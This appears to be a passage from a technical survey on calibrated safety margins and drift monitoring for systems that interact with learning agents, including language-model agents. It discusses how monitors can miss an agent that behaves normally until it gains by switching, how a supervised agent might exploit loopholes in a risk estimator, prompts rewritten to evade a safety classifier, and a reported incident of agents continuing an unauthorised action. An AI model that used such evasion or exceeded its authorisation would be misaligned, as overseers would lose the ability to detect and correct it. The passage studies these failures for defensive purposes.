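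A low-confidence forecast does not necessarily prepare for the worst case. The model by Lu and colleagues gives each person 96 possible movements, so a uniform forecast assigns about 1 percent to the most dangerous one, even when someone is deliberately making it and the true probability is 100 percent. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) therefore proposes guarding equally against every action whose probability exceeds a threshold, instead of weighting actions by probability.

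*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to people who react to the robot. The robot jointly infers β and whether the person is leading or is following the robot's plan. While the model fits, the robot ignores reactions it considers very improbable. When the model fits badly in both roles, the robot goes back to guarding against everything the person could physically do. This protects against unfamiliar behaviour, but only after the person has shown enough of it.

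*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how long such a correction can take. In its simulation, a car turns left while an oncoming driver either goes straight or turns. The car prepares for both possibilities until a chosen moment, then commits to the one it estimates is more likely. When it committed after a third of a second with a wrong prior, the average minimum gap was −1.55 metres, meaning that the cars overlapped. When it waited for the maximum time learning could take, that average was at least 0.54 metres for every prior tested. This wait is long enough because the driver's intention stays fixed; if the driver could change intention after the car commits, no wait would be long enough.

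### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) aims to bound the probability that an action causes harm under the true hypothesis, or *theory*, without knowing which theory that is. Its method is to find a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic and use that theory's prediction as an upper bound, instead of estimating the risk by averaging over theories. A guardrail can then reject any action whose bound is too high.

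If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the method picks the theory with the largest product

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

The bound uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted risk of harm. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so any theory with a larger product must predict a higher risk. The chosen theory's prediction is therefore at least as high as the true risk. Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds permanently after some number of observations, but their theorem does not give that number.

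When observations depend on one another, as they do when an agent learns, the true theory may never dominate. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior never drops below 0.05 percent.

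The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then a valid bound. Unlike the bound for independent data, it applies from the first observation. But designers do not know the true theory's prior, so they must assume a minimum for it.

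Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose one of ten options at each of up to 25 steps. An option "exploded" and ended the episode if its reward exceeded a limit. The 1,024 theories had equal priors, so 95 percent confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. When α was very small, the guardrails rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but kept rewards low. With α near 1, they rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

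The choice of risk threshold also matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent that takes a 10 percent risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps has a 93 percent chance of causing one. A guardrail that knows the true theory can therefore still allow frequent harm, even when no other agent is involved.

### When no theory describes the learner

The bound for dependent data can cover a van that learns, because a theory can describe a whole sequence of changing behaviour. Suppose that under one theory, with a prior of 90 percent, the van yields in 99.5 percent of encounters and this rate never changes. Under another 1,000 theories, with a prior of 0.01 percent each, the van yields at that rate until a particular encounter and then fails to yield in 95 percent of encounters. The van actually changes at encounter 201.

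Averaging over the theories puts the risk at that encounter at about 0.5 percent. The cautious bound is 95 percent, which is correct, but it is also 95 percent at each of the 200 earlier encounters. At every encounter, the theory that the van will change at that point fits the past as well as any other, so it has kept at least its prior probability and remains in the set. The car is protected from the change because it never relied on the van to yield. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem.

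Now suppose the list contains only fixed failure rates of 0.5, 10 and 95 percent, with equal priors. For δ = 5 percent, α must be below 1.7 percent, so the designers choose 1 percent. After 200 yields, only the lowest rate remains in the set. The van then changes and fails to yield five times in a row. The 10 percent theory now has only 0.6 percent of the probability, so the guardrail still excludes it. The guardrail's bound is therefore 0.5 percent, lower than the original model's estimate of 2.9 percent, even though the van now never yields.

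This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the true theory to have a positive prior. The proof relies on the true theory generating the data, so its probability tends not to fall much relative to the others. If no theory on the list generated the data, there is no guarantee that a sufficiently pessimistic one stays in the set. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory can predict everyday traffic well and still underestimate the risk of a rare collision.

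A vague theory that "anything could happen" doesn't solve the problem if it gives yielding and not yielding equal probability from the start. After 200 yields, it is less probable than the reliable-van theory by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. To remain plausible, it has to predict ordinary behaviour until some unknown date and uncertainty afterwards, which brings back the permanent caution that the 1,001 theories caused.

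Longer lists of theories face the obstacle from the theorems on mutual prediction, because a van that models the guardrail may follow a rule that no theory on the list describes. Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern that the agent the guardrail supervises might learn to find loopholes in an imperfect risk estimator. The agent would then propose the actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong, so even a low average error would be weak evidence that the actions the guardrail allows are safe.

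## What happens to the guarantees when the agents are language models?

Companies now run many software agents on language models, which are neural networks that read a text and continue it. Such an agent might order supplies, write code or negotiate with another company's agent. Its behaviour depends partly on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Operators normally freeze the weights before release, so the agent may look like a reactive agent with a fixed response rule.

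Frozen weights do not keep the behaviour constant, though. The rule that leads from the context, the text the network reads, to the next reply stays fixed. But the context usually includes messages from other agents, and the same request can get a different reply after a hundred such messages than after one. As at the crossing, whether the behaviour is fixed depends on what counts as one case. If the operator clears the context after every job, the effect of the messages ends with the job. If the agent keeps notes or shares a message board with others, the effect carries over, and the agent is in practice a learning agent.

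The operator can also replace the model with a new version, which changes the response rule in one step for every agent that runs on the model.

### Calibrated alone, tested in company

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) measures how messages from other agents affect a conformal guarantee. The prediction sets contain answers to multiple-choice questions, and a miss means the set omits the correct answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a calibrated guarantee still holds under social influence, not whether anyone can predict another agent's next move.

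The model gives each possible answer a probability. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the correct answer, and the prediction set contains every answer whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold. In an illustration by Hu and Su, the threshold is 0.42. Answering alone, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. When the model answers the same question after reading responses from several peers who all favour the same wrong answer, it gives the correct answer 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

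Hu and Su calibrated four open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on questions they answered alone. They then tested the models on questions followed by an invented conversation in which six peers stated their answers. With a 90 percent target, coverage rose to about 94 percent when the peers disagreed with one another or agreed on the correct answer. When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent. With a 95 percent target, it fell to 86 percent. A 99 percent target prevented the loss, but only because the sets then contained almost every answer.

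Coverage falls more in the low-confidence subgroup than on average. This subgroup is the tenth of the questions whose correct answers were just probable enough to enter the set when the model answered alone. The table gives coverage for each model with its own threshold, and for a predictor that averages the four models' probabilities.

| Predictor | All questions, alone | All questions, wrong peers | Low-confidence subgroup, alone | Low-confidence subgroup, wrong peers |
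|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 90% | 76% | 87% | 47% |
| Qwen-7B | 90% | 60% | 87% | 36% |
| Llama-8B | 90% | 73% | 88% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 76% |
| Gemma-9B | 90% | 90% | 87% | 71% |

Gemma-9B kept its overall coverage, while Qwen-7B lost a third of it. This difference could not be predicted from their confidence when they answered alone, since both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.75. Peers that gave wrong answers lowered that probability by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen, almost to zero. Averaging the four models helped little, because they all read the same conversation and their errors moved in the same direction.

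The subgroup figures are less certain than the overall ones because the subgroup contains only about 15 questions in each test, and its coverage varied by about 20 percentage points between random splits of the data. But the drop appeared for every model. The overall loss was larger, at 20 points, when Hu and Su used six models and seven types of task. A rule that used the sets to decide when a system may act without a human also failed under this influence.

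### Which repairs work

Weighted conformal prediction cannot restore the coverage. The questions are equally common before and after, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same. Treating the conversation as part of the case would not help, because the calibration data contain no conversations with peers to reweight. Hu and Su add that someone who controls the messages can change them after the designers estimate how common each kind is.

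Calibrating each model separately helps only a little. With one threshold for all four models, Llama seemed unaffected, with 99 percent coverage, while Qwen's coverage fell to 34 percent. Separate thresholds remove this distortion, but three of the four models still miss the 90 percent target, as the table shows. Each model's threshold still comes from answers it gave alone.

Calibrating on answers given under the same peer influence, the same remedy as for reactive agents, restored the averaged predictor's overall coverage to 90 percent and raised its coverage in the low-confidence subgroup from 47 to 84 percent. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answers, because the probability an answer needed to be included dropped from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. Only 3.6 percent of the sets contained a single answer, compared with 44.6 percent under the original calibration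 without peers.

Hu and Su object that designers cannot know in advance which questions will arrive with misleading messages. Designers could still use the lower threshold for every question, since lowering it can only add answers to a set. Coverage would then hold with or without the peers, but the sets would be needlessly large whenever the peers were right or absent. The guarantee would also cover only the kind and strength of influence found in the calibration data, which new peers might exceed.

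### How strongly peers influence other models

The experiment used multiple-choice questions, open models much smaller than the ones companies usually deploy as agents, and fabricated peers who stated answers without reasons. Real agents exchange arguments and can check each other's work. Other studies suggest that the effect is common but that its size is hard to predict.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to some degree. Conformity was strong when the peers' answer resembled the model's own and negligible when the two were far apart. Ten peers often had no more effect than five.

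Studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion weights conformed in 7 percent of cases when seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 28 percent for the smallest models. But the largest model that Hu and Su tested, Qwen2.5-32B, had only 63 percent coverage when its peers were wrong, and 30 percent in its low-confidence subgroup. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8 percent of agents running on a small Qwen model gave in to the majority, compared with 39 percent on a larger Qwen model and 90 percent on Llama. A designer would have to measure peer influence for each model. Hu and Su found that models that change more of their answers under pressure also tend to lose more coverage, even when the two are measured on different tasks.

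Making a model ignore its peers also has a drawback, because peers are often right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models keep a correct answer when peers are wrong and how often they accept a correction when peers are right. Letting the model reason before answering was the only intervention that improved both. This result applies to subjects in which the models can reliably work out the answer. Agents that reason may therefore lose less coverage than the models in Hu and Su's experiment, but nobody has yet repeated that experiment with them.

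Peer influence also appears outside the laboratory. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a 2026 incident in which agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason for continuing an unauthorised action. This does not prove that their peers influenced them, and Anderson notes that the agents may have been justifying something they were already doing.

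### Groups that depend on their past

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when every agent influences every other. They simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran the same model and each held one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the others' opinions and stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the choices well:

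P(first opinion) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h))).

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own preference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, a mild preference for the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, each agent chooses the first opinion with probability 69 percent, so support for it grows until about 99 percent of the group holds it. If 90 percent of the group starts with the second opinion, each agent chooses the first with probability 8 percent. The group then settles with about 94 percent holding the second opinion, which its members would not have chosen by themselves. With β at 2, both outcomes are possible as long as h is below about 0.27.

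For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion it doesn't prefer. The figure was about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. In some simulations, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed those agents. Some groups kept the new opinion after the removal.

Calibration is difficult even though every agent follows a fixed rule, because two groups with identical members and instructions can behave in opposite ways if they started differently. If designers record only groups that started evenly divided, their data will show near-unanimous support for the first opinion. A prediction set based on those data will miss almost every time in a group that has settled on the second.

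The paper's title suggests more than the simulations establish. "Misalignment" here means that a group goes against the preference it shows when its opinions start evenly split, and the pairs of opinions include cats versus dogs as well as political questions. The agents saw only lists of opinions and did little or no reasoning before they replied. The results do not show whether a group would abandon a safety rule in the same way.

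### New versions under old names

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models without changing their names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that the system's behaviour changed dramatically between mid-August and early October, even though the audit used the same interface. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran an identical test on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured strength of coupling between two parts of the system averaged 1.18 in May and was zero in all eight June runs. The paper infers from this one case that the provider had silently updated the model.

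A better model can still invalidate a calibration. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models in which the newer version was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On one set of programming tasks, the older versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify such failures in advance, but none was best for every task and update. The newer model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the two versions more often added useful information for code.

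Changing a setting can have a similar effect to changing the version. Kaplan trained two open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their answers to unrelated questions shifted. One of the models can reason before it answers. Its answers looked unaffected with reasoning on, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a margin calibrated with reasoning on may not hold after that change. Kaplan induced the shift deliberately in two small models, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause similar shifts.

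Adaptive conformal inference, which widens its prediction sets after they miss the true value, can respond to a new release without being told about it in advance. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applied it to hourly quality scores for 50 AI agents. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the forecast intervals widened by 35 percent within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage during that time.

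This is weak evidence about safety margins. Gao and colleagues show the response in detail for only one release, and they forecast a composite score, not what an agent will do. The score includes online sentiment and download numbers, so it can change because people are talking about a release. We can infer little from the 48 hours about how long an updated agent's actions take to become predictable again. Their results on groups of agents are more useful. With a coverage target of 80 percent and the same interval width for all agents, coverage averaged only 65 percent for the 15 most volatile agents. Calibrating those agents separately raised their coverage to 80 percent and made their intervals 22 percent wider.

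### Can one model predict another?

Designers could also try to forecast what a particular agent will do, and the simplest method is to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy. They measured how well predictions matched the situations in which each behaviour was more common, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour scored 0.04 and understated harmful behaviour.

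An outside model that read a record of the target's past behaviour scored about 0.3. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average behaviour of the other models, which uses no information about the target. But this average scored lowest, at −0.09, where an agent has to follow a policy over many steps. Training a model on its own record improved some of its self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

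Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested prediction of opponents that learn. The experiment examines an assumption in Kang's equilibrium result, that agents can infer each other's strategies from play. The game was hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which has the payoffs of matching pennies. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every move the opponents made. Some of these algorithms modelled how the other player learns.

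GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had to estimate from past rounds what its opponent believed and then forecast the opponent's next move. Its forecasts were typically off by about 21 percentage points. When it was given the opponent's actual beliefs, the error fell to 12 points, and it chose the better action in 96 percent of decisions, up from 67 percent. This comparison covers only 54 decisions. In a separate test, the model's own estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than guessing the same value every time.

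Xie and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the opponent's moves. Its typical error was 11 points when it was given the opponent's type and 23 points when it had only the history. Training on examples that often left out the opponent's type reduced the squared error by about a third, but made forecasts worse for the simplest kind of learner. A designer who faces another company's agent is usually in the harder position of not knowing the agent's type or beliefs.

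Prediction may be easier when the models resemble each other. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to the behavior of humans and language models in a game. Among three of the models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, a program developed for one also described the other two well after the program's parameters were refitted. These programs described humans less well than a program developed for humans did. The program developed for another OpenAI model, GPT OSS 120B, failed to describe the other players, so the similarity does not extend to every agent a system might encounter.

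Designers can predict an agent's behavior more accurately if they have access to its weights. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of the target model to read one written chain of reasoning and predict how likely the target was to give the same answer again and which parts of the question the answer depended on. The trained copy was more accurate on both tasks than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. The method performed worse when it did not start from the target's own weights, so a company could use it for its own agents but not for a competitor's closed model. The training data also come from repeated runs of one version of the target, so the company would have to test the forecaster again after an update before relying on it.

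## When does a margin fail without anyone noticing?

Companies rarely announce updates to their agents, and local drivers never tell the operator that they have worked out how the car behaves. The operator has to infer these changes from the car's records of how far off each prediction was and whether the other agent left the tube. One miss doesn't prove that the margin has failed, because a working margin with 90 percent coverage misses one time in ten. Statistical tests can detect when misses have become too frequent, but they may need thousands of encounters, and some failures don't show up in the records.

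### Betting against the guarantee

An operator could test every month whether the miss rate is still 10 percent. But Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test, repeated indefinitely, eventually raises a false alarm even if nothing has changed.

A betting test avoids this. A hypothetical gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each encounter, on whether the other agent will leave the tube. The odds are fair if the miss rate is 10 percent, so no strategy makes money on average while the guarantee holds. A result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the gambler's wealth then has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

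Suppose the gambler suspects that the miss rate has risen to 30 percent. The best bet triples the wealth after a miss (0.3/0.1) and multiplies it by 7/9 after a hit (0.7/0.9). This bet is fair at the old miss rate, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the rate is 30 percent, 30 encounters contain about 9 misses and 21 hits, which multiply the wealth by 3⁹ × (7/9)²¹, or about 100. The alarm therefore comes after about 30 encounters.

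In general, if the miss rate rises from p to q, each encounter adds an average of

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

to the logarithm of the wealth, and the alarm takes about ln(100)/D encounters. For a rise from 10 to 30 percent, D is 0.154. For a rise from 10 to 12 percent it is only 0.0021, so detection takes about 2,200 encounters. The smaller rise also causes more extra misses before the alarm, about 44 compared with 6.

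This calculation assumes that the true miss rate started at exactly 10 percent. Even with 1,000 calibration cases, a miss rate of 12 percent may only mean that the calibration sample was unlucky. An operator can avoid alarms in such cases by testing against 12 percent, but then a real rise to 12 percent will almost never trigger one.

### When the change comes late

The calculation also assumes that the change happens as soon as the test begins. The gambler slowly loses money while nothing is wrong and has to win it back after a change. The table shows roughly how many encounters detection takes after the change.

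| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Change at the start | Change after 1,000 encounters | Change after 1,000 encounters, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 790 | 95 |
| 20% | 100 | 930 | 330 |
| 15% | 380 | 1,270 | 1,200 |
| 12% | 2,200 | 3,100 | 4,300 |

The last column uses a remedy from *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026). The gambler divides the initial wealth among many accounts and starts betting with a new one at each encounter. The account that starts just after the change has lost nothing, but it holds only about 1/21,000 of the initial wealth. Restarting speeds up detection of large changes but, in this example, delays detection of the smallest one.

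Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that without restarts, the delay can grow in proportion to the quiet period before the change. Restarting limits this to growth with the logarithm of that period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that no test with a permanent limit on false alarms can improve on logarithmic growth for every possible time of change.

### Using the size of the errors

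A *conformal test martingale* takes into account the size of each error, which a test that counts only misses ignores. After each encounter, the operator calculates what share of all the errors so far, including the new one, are at least as large as the new one. If the encounters are exchangeable, this share, called a p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from a small correction for ties. The gambler bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly in this way. For example, a gambler who expects larger errors can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p, which gives 1.48 for an unusually large error with p = 0.02 and 0.6 for a small one with p = 0.9. While exchangeability holds, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

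A test of exchangeability also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new mix of pedestrians who are easier to predict. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, therefore reweight the old cases to match the new conditions, much as weighted conformal prediction does, and bet on the reweighted p-values. In one experiment on medical spending data, they changed the mix of people in a way that raised coverage. The standard test still raised an alarm, but the weighted test did not.

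With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the test needed an average of 115 to 192 observations on three datasets to detect harmful changes, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes. A method that tracked only the misses, and had to set aside extra data, needed 475 to 813. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents another way to ignore harmless changes, which is to raise an alarm only when the model's average loss rises too far above its normal level.

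WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. If a car's main test raised an alarm and the input test did not, that would suggest that the traffic looks the same but people respond to it differently, as they would if they had learned. However, none of these datasets contained agents that react to the predictor. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their general theorem, which now allows new cases to depend on which cases came before but not on their order. What a driver has learned often depends on the order of events, so an operator can't generally use the theorem to build a test that tolerates a known pattern of learning.

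### A pool that absorbs the change

If each new error joins the pool that later errors are compared with, errors recorded after a change gradually make the new behaviour look normal. The gambler then stops winning, possibly before the alarm goes off. Comparing every new error with a fixed set of reference encounters prevents this, but that set is only a sample, and a gambler could make money from its random quirks. In the version that Liu and colleagues improve, the gambler pays a fee on every bet to cover this sampling error.

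Because of the fee, the test can't reliably detect small changes, however long it runs. In its simplest form, the fee is 0.043 with 1,000 reference encounters and a 5 percent allowance for an unrepresentative sample. A bet then makes money on average only if the average rank of the new errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves more than 0.043 away from one half. If misses rise from 10 to 30 percent and the errors are otherwise spread as before, the average rank moves by 0.1, so the test will find the change. If misses rise only to 12 percent, the average rank moves by 0.01, and the gambler can't expect to profit. Bringing the fee below 0.01 would take more than 18,000 reference encounters.

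Liu and colleagues found that an earlier detector of this kind took about nine times as long to find a change after 4,000 normal observations. Their version with restarts found changes two to five times faster than earlier tests did after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

### Slow learning and rare failures

Suppose local drivers grow bolder, so that the miss rate rises from 10 percent by one percentage point every 1,000 encounters. Even a gambler who always bets on the correct current rate needs about 3,000 encounters to multiply the starting stake by 100, and by then the miss rate is 13 percent.

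Frequent software updates can hide this rise from a test of exchangeability. Each update can change how others behave, so the operator has to restart the test with fresh reference data. If the company updates its planner every 1,000 encounters without recalibrating the margin, the miss rate reaches 20 percent after ten updates. But the rate rises by only one point between restarts, which would typically multiply the gambler's wealth by no more than about 1.2. A test against the promised 10 percent miss rate can continue through every update, because that limit doesn't change.

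With adaptive conformal inference, the miss rate no longer serves as a warning sign, so the operator has to monitor the radius or the errors instead.

A test on all encounters can be slow to detect a failure confined to rare cases. Suppose 2 percent of encounters involve children on scooters, and the margin's coverage for them falls from 90 percent to zero. The overall miss rate rises only to 11.8 percent, so the test takes about 2,700 encounters to raise an alarm, including 54 misses involving these children. A separate test for this group could multiply its wealth by 5 after each miss and reach 125 after three in a row, which would take about 150 encounters overall. If misses become concentrated in close encounters but the overall rate stays at 10 percent, the overall test can fail to detect the change at all.

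The operator has to decide in advance which groups to test. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a choice between sensitivity to particular changes and coverage of many possible ones. The loss of sensitivity from broader coverage can be modest. If the gambler splits the initial wealth equally among 100 groups, detecting the scooter failure takes six misses instead of three. But a group that nobody thought of gets no money. Farran also found that detection took much longer when a change affected only part of the data.

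Errors can also go unnoticed because they cancel out. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose model assigns each move a 75 percent chance of success. An unmodelled wind raises this to 95 percent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for moves to the left. If the robot moves both ways equally often, its overall success rate is still 75 percent. The paper shows that a monitor based on a single score can miss such systematic errors. Its own monitor can also bet on features such as the robot's position, which considerably reduced the number of undetected errors across 925 test cases. The method checks a probability model of the environment, so it could also monitor the model behind a Bayesian bound.

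### An agent that waits

An agent may behave exactly as it did in calibration until it gains by behaving differently, like the driver who yields 999 times and then pulls out. The records contain no warning of the switch, so a test with a 1 percent limit on false alarms has at most a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm before it happens. After the switch, the test needs several misses to reach its threshold, and the first miss may be a collision. If the agent then returns to normal behaviour, the test may never raise an alarm.

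### Outcomes that the car never observes

All these tests require data on what the other agent did, but a car that always gives way provides none on how other drivers respond when it goes first. If a later version of the planner goes first more often, it relies on a margin that nobody has checked.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines *counterfactual coverage* as the share of all rounds in which the prediction set for an action would have contained the outcome if the system had chosen that action. This can differ greatly from the coverage in the records. For example, a car might go first only when pedestrians stand well back, and those pedestrians are the easiest to predict. In one simulated case, where the chance of choosing an action could be as low as 1 in 1,000, adaptive conformal inference kept the recorded coverage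 at 90 percent, but its sets for a rarely chosen action would have covered only about 42 percent of that action's outcomes.

Their correction gives rare observations more weight. If the car had a 5 percent chance of going first and the pedestrian then left the tube, the update counts this as 20 misses, to represent similar encounters in which the car waited. In a simulation with two actions, the correction reduced the error in counterfactual coverage from at least 25 percentage points to less than 2. The benefit disappeared when the researchers supplied badly wrong probabilities for the actions, though a variant that also models the outcomes kept the error to about 3 points. On data from an online shop and share prices, ordinary methods were already close to the target, so the correction made little difference.

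The guarantee allows outcomes to depend on all earlier events, so it can cover agents that learn, as long as they can't anticipate the system's random choice. But it requires the system to take every action with some minimum probability. If a car goes first in 1 percent of encounters, 20,000 encounters provide only about 200 cases to learn from, and each one exposes a pedestrian to the risk the margin is meant to control. The method also covers only single choices, not the long sequences of actions that make up a drive.

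### Partial feedback and no feedback

A system may also learn only part of what happened after it acted. For example, a car's sensors might record whether a pedestrian left the tube but not where the pedestrian went. In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) show that this feedback is enough to keep the average success rate on target for any sequence of events. Their method moves towards safer but less efficient options after each failure. It needs one option that always succeeds, such as a set containing every behaviour.

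If the system sees the exact outcome only when it falls inside the set, it can't distinguish a large error from a small one. Yang and colleagues prove that the long-run miss rate can still approach its target or stay below it, even if an opponent adapts to the system's earlier choices. In a test on 50,000 image classifications, the miss rate approached the 15 percent target when the scoring rule changed over time. On measurements of aircraft wing noise, the method stayed below its target miss rate but needed larger sets than a method that saw every outcome.

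The hardest case is a system that never finds out whether any of its predictions were correct. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider it in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round their method either outputs a prediction set or pays for the correct answer, for example by passing the case to a human expert. Over T rounds it asks for the answer in a random share T^(−1/3) of them, and its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most

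(2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where M is the number of thresholds it can choose from. With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, it asks in 1 percent of rounds and the shortfall is at most 4.7 percentage points. With 8,000 rounds, it asks in 5 percent of them and the shortfall could be as large as 24 points.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that checks prompts to a language model for safety risks. On prompts that people had rewritten to evade detection, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79 to 59 percent. Coverage stayed above the theoretical limit, but the sets grew larger. The guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it does not apply when users change their prompts in response to what the system does, or when other agents react to the car.

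### Many systems with the same blind spot

When several systems share a predictor, their margins can fail together, so one system's correct predictions may not offset another's misses. Suppose five delivery robots cross the same square, each with a margin that covers 90 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all five miss together about once in 100,000 cases. If they share one predictor, the same unusual pedestrian can cause all five to predict wrongly, and they may miss together in 10 percent of cases. Engineers call this a *common-mode error*. Each robot's own coverage is 90 percent either way, so no test on a single robot can show whether the errors are shared.

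The shared predictor can even make the fleet look safer. At least one of the five robots misses in 41 percent of cases when their errors are independent, compared with 10 percent when they always miss together. Incidents become rarer, but each one involves every robot, so none can compensate for the others. Averaging several language models gave little protection against misleading peers for a similar reason.

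Shared errors also give a monitor less evidence. If a fleet records 10,000 encounters in one day and the misses have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, the monitor can estimate the miss rate no more precisely than it could from about 99 independent encounters.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Systems that resemble each other can also cause the event that none of them predicted. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that traded shares using computer models suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, by the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, simulates a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the previous day's winners. The strategy lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 percent on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92 percent on 10 August. A fund that followed it, buying four dollars of shares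 and betting against another four for each dollar of its own capital, would have lost about 27 percent of that capital in the first three days.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund or bank had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then followed their rules for limiting losses and sold too, which moved prices further. Each rule was reasonable for a fund acting alone, but when many funds followed such rules at once, they increased the losses the rules were meant to limit. A fund that sold on 9 August also missed the recovery the next day.

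This explanation is a hypothesis, because Khandani and Lo inferred it from returns and could not see what the funds held or sold. They attributed the losses to the similarity of the portfolios and considered the use of computer models incidental, so the case is relevant to any group of systems with similar safety rules. A fund could not learn from its records of earlier years how its holdings would behave when competitors sold the same shares at the same time.

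The table lists the ways a margin can fail unnoticed and the evidence that would reveal each of them.

| Cause | What the operator observes | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents learn slowly | Each period looks like the one before | A test against the original target that continues through software updates |
| Misses fall in a rare group | Overall coverage close to 90% | A separate test for that group, chosen in advance |
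| Errors in opposite directions cancel out | The expected average | Tests that take account of place, direction and situation |
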